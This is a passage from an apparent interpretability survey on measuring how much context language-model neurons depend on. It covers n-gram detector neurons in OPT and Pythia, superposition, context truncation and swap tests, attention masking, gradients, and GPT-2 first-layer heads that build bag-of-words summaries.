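Voita and colleagues extended the analysis to longer sequences, in less detail. For bigrams, they report only coverage. As with single tokens, fewer bigrams are enough to account for 95% of a neuron's activations in larger models.

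Part of this trend could be due to how often the neurons fire. A neuron that fires five times in the whole sample can't have more than five triggers, whatever it responds to. Neurons in larger OPT models fire less often, even excluding dead neurons, so bigram coverage would probably fall with model size even if the neurons were no more specialised. Without hit rates, we can't separate the two explanations.

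For trigrams, Voita and colleagues applied both conditions but allowed up to 50 triggers per neuron instead of five. Larger models again had more detectors, and each layer mostly covered trigrams that lower layers did not. The number of trigrams with a detector rose sharply at 30 billion parameters. The researchers take this as a sign that the largest models can represent new families of features.

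The trigram test is weaker than the single-token test, even though the percentages are the same. Most distinct trigrams in a sample of 5 million tokens occur only once, and the procedure sets no minimum number of occurrences. If a neuron fires on a trigram that occurs once, that trigram's hit rate is automatically 100%. Suppose a neuron responds to beekeeping and fires 40 times in the sample, all in one article and each time on a trigram found nowhere else. Its 40 triggers have perfect coverage and hit rates, so it passes as a trigram detector although it responds to the topic. A stricter test would count only trigrams that occur many times in unrelated documents. Rare tokens cause the same problem in the single-token test, but to a lesser extent, because each token in the vocabulary occurs about 100 times on average.

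### Detectors that suppress their own triggers

Voita and colleagues multiplied each token detector's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every possible next token. The detectors often raise the scores of plausible continuations, as expected from earlier work. But over 80% of the detectors also lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them, whereas a random vector would lower any given token's score about half of the time.

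They conclude that the model actively removes information about the current token, which it no longer needs once it starts predicting the next one. The model may also be avoiding repetition, since most words rarely follow themselves and lowering the current token's score directly improves the prediction. The weights are consistent with both explanations. Ablating the detectors and checking whether later layers can still identify the current token would help decide between them.

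It is unclear whether early neurons in newer models do the same. OPT's neurons read one direction in the residual stream, but many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons, which read two. A gated neuron computes

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x),

where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it is almost never exactly zero. The on-off test therefore needs a threshold before it can apply to these models, and it should treat positive and negative activations separately, because they push the residual stream in opposite directions.

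*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the directions that gated neurons read with those they write in 12 models. A neuron tends to strengthen what it detects if its input vector w_in and output vector point the same way, and to remove what it detects if they point in opposite directions. In all 12 models, the median neuron leaned towards strengthening in the early layers and towards removal in the last ones. OPT's suppressing detectors, by contrast, are in the first half of the network.

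The two findings are compatible. A median over a whole layer would hardly change if one neuron in several hundred behaved differently, and Gerstner and Schütze did not check which of their neurons respond to single tokens. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that early neurons in current models mostly remove the current token.

### Neurons for compound words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recognise two-word phrases in Pythia models. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "living room", whose words mean something different together than apart. They excluded pairs in which one word makes the other very likely, because a neuron could pass by detecting only that word. For each compound, they collected sequences of 24 tokens in three groups:

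- up to 2,000 that end in the compound, such as "social security"
- up to 4,000 that end in its first word and a different second word, such as "social media"
- up to 4,000 that end in its second word after a different first word, such as "national security"

Probes were then trained to separate the compound from the other two groups using one neuron's activation at the last token. For each compound, many neurons did this almost perfectly.

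The third group makes this result informative because a neuron that fired on every "security" would also fire on "national security", and with full groups only a third of its activations would be on the compound. A neuron that separates the groups must therefore depend on something before the current token, probably the previous token, which an attention head could have copied to the current position.

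But the other 22 tokens could also have contributed. "Social security" tends to appear in texts about pensions and "national security" in texts about defence, so a neuron that combines "security" with the topic could score well without responding to "social". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably contain such cues. The probe results show that these neurons respond to more than the current token, but not that two tokens are enough.

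On a larger corpus of 300 million tokens, the neurons looked much less specific because they also fired on many unrelated n-grams. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model responds both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". On a different sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe". A researcher who relied on only the probe or only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects just "prime factors" or just a fragment of German.

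A neuron with many triggers can be as local as a neuron with one. All these triggers are short sequences, so the neuron's activation could still be a fixed function of the last few tokens. In practice, though, nobody can list every trigger from examples, and one that depends on wider context could easily be among those missed.

### Combining three neurons to detect "social security"

If each neuron responds to many phrases, later layers could still identify a phrase by adding up the activations of several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues picked three neurons from the same layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly stay inactive on phrases that contain only one of the two words. Each neuron also fires on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". Because their other triggers differ, the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly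 from every other token combination in the data.

Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "national security" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "prime factors" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "blood pressure" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "credit card" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A threshold of 5 on the sum of the neurons' activations picks out "social security", but no threshold on a single neuron does, because each neuron responds more strongly to some other input.

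This arrangement is an example of superposition, and it lets a layer recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. Suppose each phrase activates exactly three neurons with a strength of 1. With 999 neurons, one can choose 166,167 groups of three so that no two groups share more than one neuron. Each neuron then responds to 499 phrases, but the activations of a phrase's three neurons sum to 3 when that phrase is present and at most 1 when another phrase is present instead, so these sums distinguish all 166,167 phrases.

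The scheme works because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given position. If three other phrases could be present at once, each might activate a different neuron in the "social security" group, and the sum would reach 3 by mistake. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes n-grams unusually well suited to superposition. Properties such as the language or topic of a text can occur together in many combinations, so sharing neurons among them is more likely to cause such errors.

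The models' weights provide some indirect support. A neuron in such a scheme needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that it stays off unless its input closely matches one of its triggers. This combination was most pronounced in the early layers of every Pythia model the researchers examined. However, the weights don't show which phrases a neuron responds to, and the "social security" result covers only combinations that occurred in the data.

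### Neurons or learned features as the unit

If three neurons together represent "social security", testing each one separately for locality can miss that their combined signal is local. Suppose one of the three also fires throughout French text. Its activation then depends on wide context, but a later layer that applies a threshold to the sum of the three could still receive a signal that depends only on the two words. If each neuron depends only on the last two tokens, their sum does too, so the test can't make the opposite error.

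Researchers often respond by studying learned features, such as those that sparse autoencoders extract from a layer's activations, instead of neurons. But individual neurons are still somewhat special as units. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best from a set of random combinations of neurons, the single neurons detected the compounds better.

In 2026, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features more directly, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that require a singular or plural verb. They ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each contributed to the choice of verb, then kept the top neurons active and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which is close to the number of sparse autoencoder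 features needed.

Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which mix contributions from all the neurons in a layer. With those coordinates, the model needed about 100 times as many units. A better method of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap.

This result doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. In the scheme with 999 neurons, any one phrase involves only three of them, so an analysis of that phrase would find a very small circuit, even though each of those neurons would also respond to 498 other phrases. Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons matter for a task. They did not test how many tasks each neuron is involved in, whether the neurons detect n-grams, or how far back their inputs reach.

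Their second experiment contains a neuron that resembles neuron A. They asked a version of the same model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to an automatically generated description, one neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation alone made the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases. If the description is right, the neuron fires on only a small fraction of the occurrences of "is", a very common token, because it also depends on what the sentence is about.

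Testing learned features for locality raises additional problems. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations, so its features may miss some of the layer's dependence on distant text. Its features can also show absorption, where a general feature fails to fire on certain inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for the token " bank" might not fire in "river bank" because another feature covers that phrase. This would lower its hit rate even if the layer as a whole responded to " bank" in the same way every time. A low hit rate is therefore less reliable evidence of dependence on wider context for a learned feature than for a neuron.

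## Measuring how much context an activation needs

A low hit rate shows that something besides the current token affects a neuron, but not how far back that influence reaches. To find out, researchers can check which tokens attention heads attend to, shorten or replace the earlier text, or compute how sensitive the activation is to each token. These tests can give different results for the same component.

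### Attention to the last five tokens

The easiest measure to compute is the share of attention that goes to nearby tokens, which requires no change to the text. Lad and colleagues reasoned that if early layers join tokens into words, early heads should attend to nearby tokens more than later heads do. They ran Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that the share of attention going to the previous five positions fell with depth.

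The result fits the detokenization account, but an attention weight doesn't measure influence. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a token with a negligible value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Attention sinks are the main example, and *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that they receive about 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B. Their share is 84% in layer 2 but only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13.

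Differences like these can create a trend by themselves. If the last five tokens received 30% of the non-sink attention in every layer, their share of all attention would be about 5% in layer 2 and 19% in layer 13. With sinks excluded, the current token and the 64 before it receive between 48% and 57% of Mistral's attention in every group of layers. Lad and colleagues studied other models and a much narrower window, so this doesn't contradict their findings, but a trend in raw attention could partly reflect a change in sinks.

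Attention also shows only the last step of the route information takes, so the residual stream at a nearby position may already contain information from distant text. The attention share therefore helps in deciding which heads to study, but it does not measure statistical or causal locality.

### Rerunning the model on shortened text

Context truncation measures how much earlier text affects the activation itself. In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used it to test whether the first 10% to 20% of a model's layers specialise in nearby tokens, while later layers bring in text from more than about ten tokens back.

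The team ran a model on prompts from the Pile and recorded the residual stream at a token after each layer. It then cut the prompt to its last 1, 5 or 10 tokens, ran the model again, and compared the two streams at the same token. With r for the stream on the full text, r′ for the stream on the shortened text and μ for the average stream over all tokens, the measure is

similarity = (r − μ) · (r′ − μ) / (|r − μ| |r′ − μ|).

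Subtracting μ matters because all the streams in a model tend to share a large common component. Suppose each stream is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a token-specific vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Two unrelated streams would have a cosine similarity of 0.9 before centring and 0 after it.

Sinks can distort the average. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the stream vector at the start-of-text token is 614 times as long as the median token's. In a text of 200 tokens, this one vector would add about three median lengths to the average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem with the share of variance that an autoencoder fails to explain. Leaving out 0.8% of tokens lowered this share from 1.10 to 0.21 for one autoencoder and raised it from 0.15 to 0.28 for another. Excluding sinks from both the average and the comparison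 is therefore safer.

In Google DeepMind's experiment, the median similarity for five tokens was highest in the early layers, though still below 1. It fell gradually until about layer 10, then roughly levelled off, with a small rise in the final layer. Even with ten tokens, the similarity usually wasn't close to 1. The team called this a soft specialisation. They suggested interpreting a similarity by squaring it, so 0.9 means that the two streams share about 81% of their content.

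Similarity could be high in early layers simply because the stream starts as the current token's embedding and each layer adds only a small update. Removing earlier text might then hardly matter at first, whatever the layers do. The one-token version, which keeps only the current token and a start-of-text token, controls for this. Just after layer 0, similarity was already much higher with five tokens than with one, so the nearby tokens had changed the stream by then.

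In a Pythia model, which Google DeepMind used elsewhere in the same series, the first MLP depends only on the current token, so any difference after layer 0 must come from attention heads. In GPT-2, the difference could also come from first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text, such as those Gibson identified.

The median doesn't show the large differences between tokens. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, similarity was very high for tokens made up only of letters (including word fragments, but excluding a list of common words such as "and" and "the"). It was lower for those common words and lower still for punctuation.

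The team suggested several explanations. A word fragment has little meaning until the model has joined it to its neighbours, so combining it with distant text before then may be pointless. Common words don't need this step. Commas may collect information about the preceding clause, and pronouns about the person they refer to.

Under another of the team's explanations, part of the result would be an artefact of truncation. A newline or full stop near the start of a text sometimes becomes a sink, so truncation can turn ordinary punctuation into one. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the stream at the first newline is 712 times as long as the median token's, while the streams at later newlines have ordinary lengths. If truncation removes all the earlier newlines, the next one becomes the first, and its stream may change completely even if the removed text contained nothing relevant to it.

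### A dispute over the ten-token curve

A commenter thought the experiment showed no specialisation by distance among the layers. The curves for five and ten tokens moved almost in parallel, and most of the drop in the ten-token curve came in the early layers. The ten-token version lacks only text more than ten tokens back, so the commenter concluded that the model takes in distant and nearby text in the same layers. On this reading, the sharper drop in the one-token curve shows that the nearest tokens matter most, not that the model uses them first.

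One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within the same sentence. The claim was only that early layers make less use of text a hundred tokens back, and parallel curves are compatible with that. The commenter then asked why the experiment had not included longer contexts.

The commenter has the better argument about what these curves can show. The ten-token curve can't separate the effect of the eleventh token back from that of the five-hundredth. It would fall early whether early layers mostly used the last thirty tokens or used the whole document. Curves for 50, 100 and 500 tokens could distinguish these cases.

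Even then, a drop at some layer wouldn't prove that the layer's heads attend to distant text. The commenter also pointed out that later layers can amplify an earlier difference without further attention to the missing tokens.

### Adding context one token at a time

The residual stream combines the output of many components, so its similarity is little help in understanding any one neuron. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied truncation to individual neurons of a six-layer SoLU model in *Neuron to Graph*. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most strongly and found the token in each where its activation peaked. They ran the model on this token alone, then added preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reached half its value on the full passage.

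An activation trajectory is a neuron's activation as a function of context length. Averaged over 100 neurons per layer, the trajectories were steep in the early layers and shallower in later ones, so neurons in later layers needed more context.

Individual trajectories tend to jump at particular tokens, so the smooth average comes from neurons that each respond to a few specific tokens. One neuron in layer 4, for example, depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on the fragment "idae", which ends scientific names such as "Gekkonidae" and can occur at varying distances further back. No single window length describes such a neuron's dependence well.

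Foote and colleagues also predicted when neurons would fire from a table of exact six-token sequences (the current token and the five before it). In layer 0, 97% of the table's predictions that a neuron would fire were correct, compared with 86% in layer 5. This statistical evidence suggests that six tokens determine firing less reliably in later layers. But the table predicted only 13% of the firings in layer 0 and 26% in layer 5, so the precision figures cover a small and probably unusual set of sequences.

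A trajectory shows the shortest context that restores half of the activation, but a neuron can depend on much more context than that. Suppose a neuron fires on " bank" except in articles about rivers. Its strongest activations all come from other articles, and " bank" alone will probably restore them. The trajectory would make the neuron look like a token detector because the procedure leaves out texts in which distant words prevent it from firing.

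The order in which the procedure adds tokens also matters. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) extends the context in the same way but scores each new token by its effect on the model's prediction. According to the paper, a high score means only that the token is informative given the text after it, not that it is important in isolation. If "river" occurs both 3 and 300 tokens before " bank", the nearer copy may get all the credit, even if either would have been enough.

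### What else truncation changes

Truncation removes the distant words but also changes several other things that can affect an activation.

The most obvious confound when truncating the context is position. A token at position 700 may move to position 5, which gives it a different position vector in GPT-2. The activations of neurons that respond to position will then change even if they don't depend on any earlier word. Rotary embeddings partly avoid this problem because distances within the window stay the same, but attention heads can still get information about the text's length from the causal mask.

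Truncation also reduces the number of tokens over which a head spreads its attention. If a previous-token head scores the previous token only modestly above the others, it attends to that token much more sharply in a short text. Later neurons then receive a different input, even though the identity of the distant tokens made no difference.

Short inputs that begin mid-sentence are also unlike most of the text a model processes in training. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) points out this problem for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a state forward. Truncating the context raised the prediction loss, but the paper treats this increase as an upper bound on the effect of losing that context, because a model trained on shortened text would probably have had a lower loss. Truncation can similarly exaggerate how much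 a neuron depends on distant words.

The result also depends on how researchers compare the two runs. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) truncated the input to HuBERT, a speech transformer. A classifier that identifies speech sounds from HuBERT's activations made about as many errors as on the full recording once the window reached 2 seconds, but the activations themselves did not settle until it reached 4 seconds. A change too small to affect one use of an activation may still matter to another, so "enough context" is meaningful only with a stated measure and threshold.

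### Replacing the distant text

Other interventions avoid some of these problems:

| Test | Positions | Earlier tokens competing for attention | Kind of locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Usually shift | Fewer | Causal, with the problems above |
| Attention mask | Stay the same | Fewer | Causal, with fewer problems |
| Swap with unrelated text | Stay the same | Same number | Causal |
| Swap with text that naturally precedes the window | Stay the same | Same number | Statistical |
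| Gradient | Stay the same | Same number | Causal, for tiny changes only |

Swapping the earlier text comes closest to the definition of a local function, which compares texts that end in the same window at the same position. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, adapted this method from brain research to measure individual units of an LSTM. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two segments joined by ", and". They kept the second segment and replaced the first in turn with 30 segments from elsewhere in the novel. Any difference in a unit's activation during the second segment therefore had to come from the earlier text.

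They defined a unit's timescale as the number of shared words after which this difference had fallen by half. In the upper layer of the word-level model, about 70% of units had a timescale below three words and about 13% had one above seven. However, a short timescale does not guarantee that a unit depends only on nearby words, because it could lose half of the difference after two words and keep the rest for a hundred.

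The result also depends on where the old and new texts meet. When the first segment ended with a full stop, most units depended little on what came before. A test that always cuts at sentence boundaries could therefore make a unit look local even if it depends heavily on earlier words within a sentence.

The choice of replacement text also matters. In the LSTMs that Khandelwal and colleagues studied, shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on the loss, but replacing them with a random passage raised it. Shuffling preserves the topic and vocabulary of the distant text, so a test that only shuffles that text would not detect a neuron's dependence on either.

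### Swaps in transformers

For a transformer, the replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original, or the window will shift. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, avoided much of this difficulty by replacing only one word at a time. They used 600-word texts and chose replacements from the five most probable alternatives. For each unit of the smallest GPT-2, they measured the average change at a distance of Δ tokens after the replaced word, relative to the change at that word itself. The results closely followed

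θ(Δ) = c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ).

The second term falls off quickly, so the first determines the influence of distant words. The first term's median weight c rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11, and its median rate of decline a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. A word 100 tokens back has about 0.1% as much effect as the current word when c = 0.1 and a = 1, as in the early layers, and about 2.5% when c = 0.25 and a = 0.5, as in the last layers.

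An untrained model responded about equally to words at every distance, so the decline comes from training. The decline also appeared in a LLaMA model. However, changing one word underestimates how much a unit depends on information that many words repeat. A neuron that responds to French text will hardly react if one word in a 600-word French passage is replaced with another French word, but replacing the whole passage with English would switch it off.

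Sentence boundaries affect how transformers use context too. Skrill and Norman-Haignere repeated the test on texts made of five 12-word sentences, without punctuation or capital letters. In later layers, words before the current sentence had less influence than their distance alone would explain. Liu and Ding (2025) measured how much a model's predictions change when its context is limited to a local window, and found that the predictions rely mainly on words in the same sentence or clause. A fixed ten-token window may therefore be long enough near the start of a sentence but too short near the end.

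*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoder features that are more active on reasoning text depend on context, by inserting the tokens that activate them most into unrelated text. Most of the features became substantially more active. The share that still depended on context ranged from under 12% in several configurations of Google's Gemma models to 55% in one.

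This shows that a few tokens are often enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the surrounding text is irrelevant. The average increase ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations, depending on the model, layer and dataset. If activations are normally distributed, an increase of 0.52 standard deviations means that a random passage with the inserted tokens has a higher activation than one without them only 64% of the time. Testing locality would also require checking whether the activation matches its value in the original text.

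### Masking attention

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and prevent heads from attending beyond the window. The tokens keep their original positions, and researchers can choose which layers or heads to restrict.

An activation can depend on earlier tokens even when every attention head is limited to the last k tokens, because information can move k − 1 positions in each layer. After L layers of attention, it can come from L(k − 1) positions back. With a five-token limit, ten layers can carry information across 40 positions. A strict test must block attention from every position in the window to every position before the window, in all layers up to the component.

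Blocking the sinks would force each head to move that attention to other tokens, because its weights must add up to one. In Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm in the tested layers than removing the head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a related failure in models that keep only recent tokens in memory. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out and recovers when the model keeps four of them.

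A mask should therefore leave the start-of-text token available, since no text precedes it and it cannot carry information about the document. Other early sinks are less safe because their streams may contain information about the words around them. Even with a suitable mask, each head has fewer tokens to attend to, so masking still changes how attention is distributed.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an activation would change after a very small change to each input. Meng and colleagues define the influence of an input x_j on an activation vector h_t as the size of the matrix of derivatives ∂h_t/∂x_j. For a single neuron, this is the length of the gradient of its activation. The method gives a value for every distance and requires no window or replacement text.

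Text is discrete, unlike speech, in which a slightly different input is still a possible sound. A point close to the embedding of "river" usually isn't the embedding of any other token, so the gradient may be little help in predicting what would happen if "lake" replaced "river".

Neurons that are off cause a more serious problem. A ReLU neuron with a clearly negative input has zero gradient with respect to every token, even if a different document would switch it on. Measuring the input to the activation function instead helps, but attention can cause the same problem. If a head gives almost all its weight to one token, small changes elsewhere hardly affect its output, even though replacing a distant token could shift the attention completely to the replacement.

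Researchers also need to check which position a gradient-based score refers to. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) uses conductance, which combines gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one and divides the effect on the prediction among parts of the model. In the paper's ten-word windows, recent positions became more important with depth, until the last word accounted for all of the importance in the final layer.

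This result and the finding that later units use more distant text probably measure different things, although they seem to contradict each other. In the final layer, only the stream at the last position affects the next prediction, so that position must receive all the importance, however far back its information came from. If the scores traced the effect to input tokens, summing over a layer would produce the same profile at every layer, because the prediction depends on the input only through that layer. The increase with depth more likely shows where each layer holds the information that the prediction uses. Rahimi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that recent positions in deep layers already contain information from earlier tokens.

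### A test for one neuron

A swap is the most direct test of a claim such as "this neuron detects two-token phrases". The procedure below combines the methods above, and the numbers in the example are invented.

1. **Choose k from the claim.** A two-token phrase means k = 2. Testing k = 1, 5, 20 and 100 as well shows where the dependence ends if the claim fails.
2. **Choose positions.** Take random positions at least a few hundred tokens into natural texts, and add extra positions where the neuron fires. Include windows that contain its usual triggers but leave it silent, since distant text may be switching it off. Weight the results so that they reflect how often each kind of position occurs.
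3. **Swap the distant text.** Keep the start-of-text token and the last k tokens, and fill the space between them with the same number of tokens from an unrelated document. Use several documents for each position, and cut them at the same kind of boundary as the original.
4. **Measure the change.** Let D(k) be the average squared difference between the original and new activations.
5. **Compute a baseline.** Replace the nearby text as well, including the current token, to obtain D(0). The score is then S(k) = 1 − D(k)/D(0).

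The score S(k) is 1 if replacing distant text doesn't change the activation, and 0 if it changes the activation as much as replacing all the text. With randomly chosen texts, D(0) is twice the activation's variance, so S(k) is on the same scale as R²(k). S(k) is easier to estimate for long windows, because a swap can use any window, while estimating R²(k) is hard when windows rarely occur twice in natural text.

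Suppose D(0) is 0.43, D(1) is 0.30 and D(2) is 0.043. The current token alone gives a score of 0.30, and two tokens give 0.90. The neuron clearly depends on the previous token, but the remaining 10% could come from anywhere in the text. Separating the result by token type helps to locate it:

| Current token | Share of positions | Average squared change at k = 2 | Share of total change |
|---|---|---|---|
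| Word fragments | 20% | 0.02 | 9% |
| Other words | 50% | 0.02 | 23% |
| Common words | 20% | 0.10 | 47% |
| Punctuation | 10% | 0.09 | 21% |

Common words and punctuation make up 30% of the positions but account for about two-thirds of the change. "Detects two-token phrases" may therefore describe the neuron well on word fragments but poorly on commas. Khandelwal and colleagues found similar differences in LSTMs, where predictions of determiners such as "the" depended only on the last ten tokens, while predictions of rare words benefited from more than 200.

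The average should also come with the distribution of changes. A value of 0.043 could mean that every activation changes by about 0.2, or that one in a thousand changes by 6.6 and the rest stay the same. In the second case, the neuron follows a local rule almost everywhere, but distant text sometimes overrides it completely.

Repeating the swaps with text that naturally precedes the same window gives a statistical score to compare with this causal one.

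Two control neurons can show whether the test works. Any neuron in Pythia's first layer should score 1 at k = 1, apart from rounding error, because its input comes only from the current token. A neuron that responds to French text should score much lower at k = 2 when the replacement documents are in other languages. If either control fails, the cause is probably a fault in the procedure, such as a shift in position or replacement texts that resemble the originals too closely.

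## Early-layer components that read the wider context

In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, one attention head favours pairs of tokens that form a word, such as " sap" and "iens". Other heads in the same layer average over dozens of preceding tokens, and some of the layer's neurons use that average to respond to British English, astronomy or computer code. An early layer can therefore be mostly local and still contain many components that use wider context. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that removing distant text changed the residual stream at common words and punctuation after only one layer.

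### How attention heads summarise recent text

Gibson worked out from GPT-2's weights how these neurons get their information. The explanation starts by separating the effects of position and token on a head's attention. After some approximations, the weight that the current position gives to position i is

A_i = p_i c(x_i) / Σ_j p_j c(x_j).

Here p_i is the weight that position i would get if all the tokens were identical, and c(x_i) is how strongly the head favours the token at that position. Gibson calls p the head's positional kernel. On typical texts, the approximation moves only about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

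Some kernels in the first layer concentrate on the last few tokens, some fall off slowly with distance, and some are nearly flat across the whole text. Gibson's explanation uses six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) whose kernels fall off slowly and whose attention depends only weakly on what the tokens are.

The denominator makes each token's weight depend on all the other tokens. If the denominator were the same for every text, a given token at a given distance would always add the same amount to the head's output, and that output would be a simple weighted sum.

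A head with a broad kernel has a nearly constant denominator because the denominator averages over many tokens. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the denominator's variance is proportional to Σ p_i², which is small when no single position dominates. For example, suppose the standard deviation of c is half its mean. The denominator then typically varies by about 7% if the head spreads its kernel evenly over 50 tokens, but by at least 45% if the head puts 90% of its kernel on one token.

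Real tokens aren't independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 web texts, with " the" as the current token. The denominators clustered around a central value, but less tightly for heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads favour very common words such as "the", and some texts contain many more of those words than others. Computer code produced outliers in heads 6 and 8. The denominators are fairly stable within one kind of text but can differ between prose and code.

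### From a summary to neurons

With fixed denominators, the six heads' combined contribution to the input of neuron n is approximately

Σ_i p_i g_n(x_i),

where p is now a single kernel that stands in for all six, and g_n(x) is the amount that token x contributes to neuron n. This is a bag-of-words summary, meaning that it depends on which tokens occur nearby but hardly on their order. First-layer heads read each token's embedding before any other head has combined it with its neighbours, so word order affects the sum only through the weights p_i. With a slowly falling kernel, a small change of position makes little difference.

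The fixed denominators come from a single "calibration text" with an ordinary share of very common words. It supplies only one number per head, and everything else comes from the model's weights, so the method can find neurons that respond to topics the text never mentions.

Gibson calculated g_n for every token in the vocabulary and kept a neuron if its twentieth-largest contribution in absolute value was above 5. The kernel scales these contributions down. If each of the last 50 tokens has a weight of 2%, a token with a contribution of 5 raises the neuron's input by 0.1, and ten such tokens raise it by 1. These neurons therefore respond to evidence that builds up over many tokens.

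Neuron 704 is a clear example, and appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Its largest positive contributions include " colour", " centre", " NHS" and " Melbourne", and its most negative ones include " color", " center", " GOP" and " baseball". The fragment " recogn" counts towards Commonwealth English and " recognize" towards American English, presumably because the tokenizer splits "recognise" but has a single token for the American spelling. The neuron was inactive on the calibration text.

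Other neurons that passed seem to respond to cryptocurrency, legal language or American football. Gibson had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, name most of them from their top 50 tokens, and some of the names are doubtful. One neuron labelled "Medical Symptoms and Conditions" has "malaria" and "headache" near the top of its list, but also "famous", "surprising" and "Genius". Gibson chose a cutoff that at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons would pass, so the reported total of "hundreds" partly reflects that choice.

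### How well the predictions hold up

To test the approximation, Gibson ran the real model on 1,000 web texts and measured the six heads' actual contributions to each selected neuron. The median correlation between predicted and actual contributions was 0.95. The predictions failed to explain a median of 14% of the variance, a little more than a correlation of 0.95 would suggest, probably because some predictions were consistently too high or too low.

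Gibson also compared texts that should activate a particular neuron with control texts. The predictions were good for an astronomy neuron but consistently too low for a religion neuron on the Bible, which has an unusual share of very common words. A calibration text closer to the Bible would probably have reduced this error.

These checks confirm that the six heads compute something close to a weighted sum, and that this sum reaches the neurons. They don't measure how much the neurons' final activations depend on it. The tests replaced the current token with " the" and measured only the six heads' contribution, but a neuron's input also includes the current token's embedding and the output of the other six heads. In ordinary text, those other inputs could often determine whether the neuron fires. Measuring the full activation before and after a context swap would show how often that happens.

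The summary also may not cover the whole document. Gibson reports that most first-layer heads put most of their attention on the last 50 tokens, and most of these six heads are probably among them. A neuron that reads the summary could therefore score poorly on a locality test with a two-token window but well on one with a 100-token window. Such a neuron isn't an n-gram detector, but it may not respond to the beginning of a long document either.

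The results apply to GPT-2 and can't carry over to Pythia's first MLP, which depends only on the current token. Rotary embeddings also cause a problem for the method. Even for a fixed current token, a head could give one word more weight than another at some positions and less at others, so a word would have no single contribution. Gibson looked briefly at Pythia and could not rule this out.

### Heads that find earlier copies of a token

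A first-layer neuron can also depend on distant text without responding to its topic. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes three heads in the same model that attend to earlier copies of the current token. It reports that head 1 attends mostly to nearby copies, while head 5 gives similar weight to copies anywhere in the text. Only about a quarter of head 10's attention goes to copies. Head 10 is also one of the six heads in Gibson's summary, so "weak dependence on content" is only approximately true of it.

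In Redwood Research's two-layer model, the outputs of heads that attend to copies of the current token depended almost entirely on that token, because every copy had the same value vector. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream itself, so a copy's value vector also depends on its position. A head that attends to several copies therefore writes the current token's embedding plus an average of the copies' position vectors.

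Neuron 1168 appears to use this average to detect tokens that last occurred far back. Head 5 raises the neuron's input by about 1.0 for every 100 tokens of average distance to the copies, counting the current token as a copy at distance zero. If the token has not occurred before, the combined contribution from position is about −0.2 after the first 200 tokens.

If the current token occurred once before, 200 tokens back, the average distance is 100 and the input rises by 1.0, which outweighs the −0.2. If it occurred 10 and 20 tokens back instead, the average distance is 10 and the input rises by only 0.1. This fits the neuron's strongest activations on real text, which tend to fall on words that recur about once a paragraph. Very common words repeat too soon to activate it.

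This evidence is more preliminary than Gibson's. It comes from the weights, with a simplified treatment of normalisation, and from a few strong activations. It doesn't show how much the current token's embedding matters or whether later layers use the neuron. But if the account is right, no short window determines the neuron's activation, because the same last ten tokens can produce different activations depending on whether a word appeared 200 tokens earlier.

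### Neurons for a token in one language

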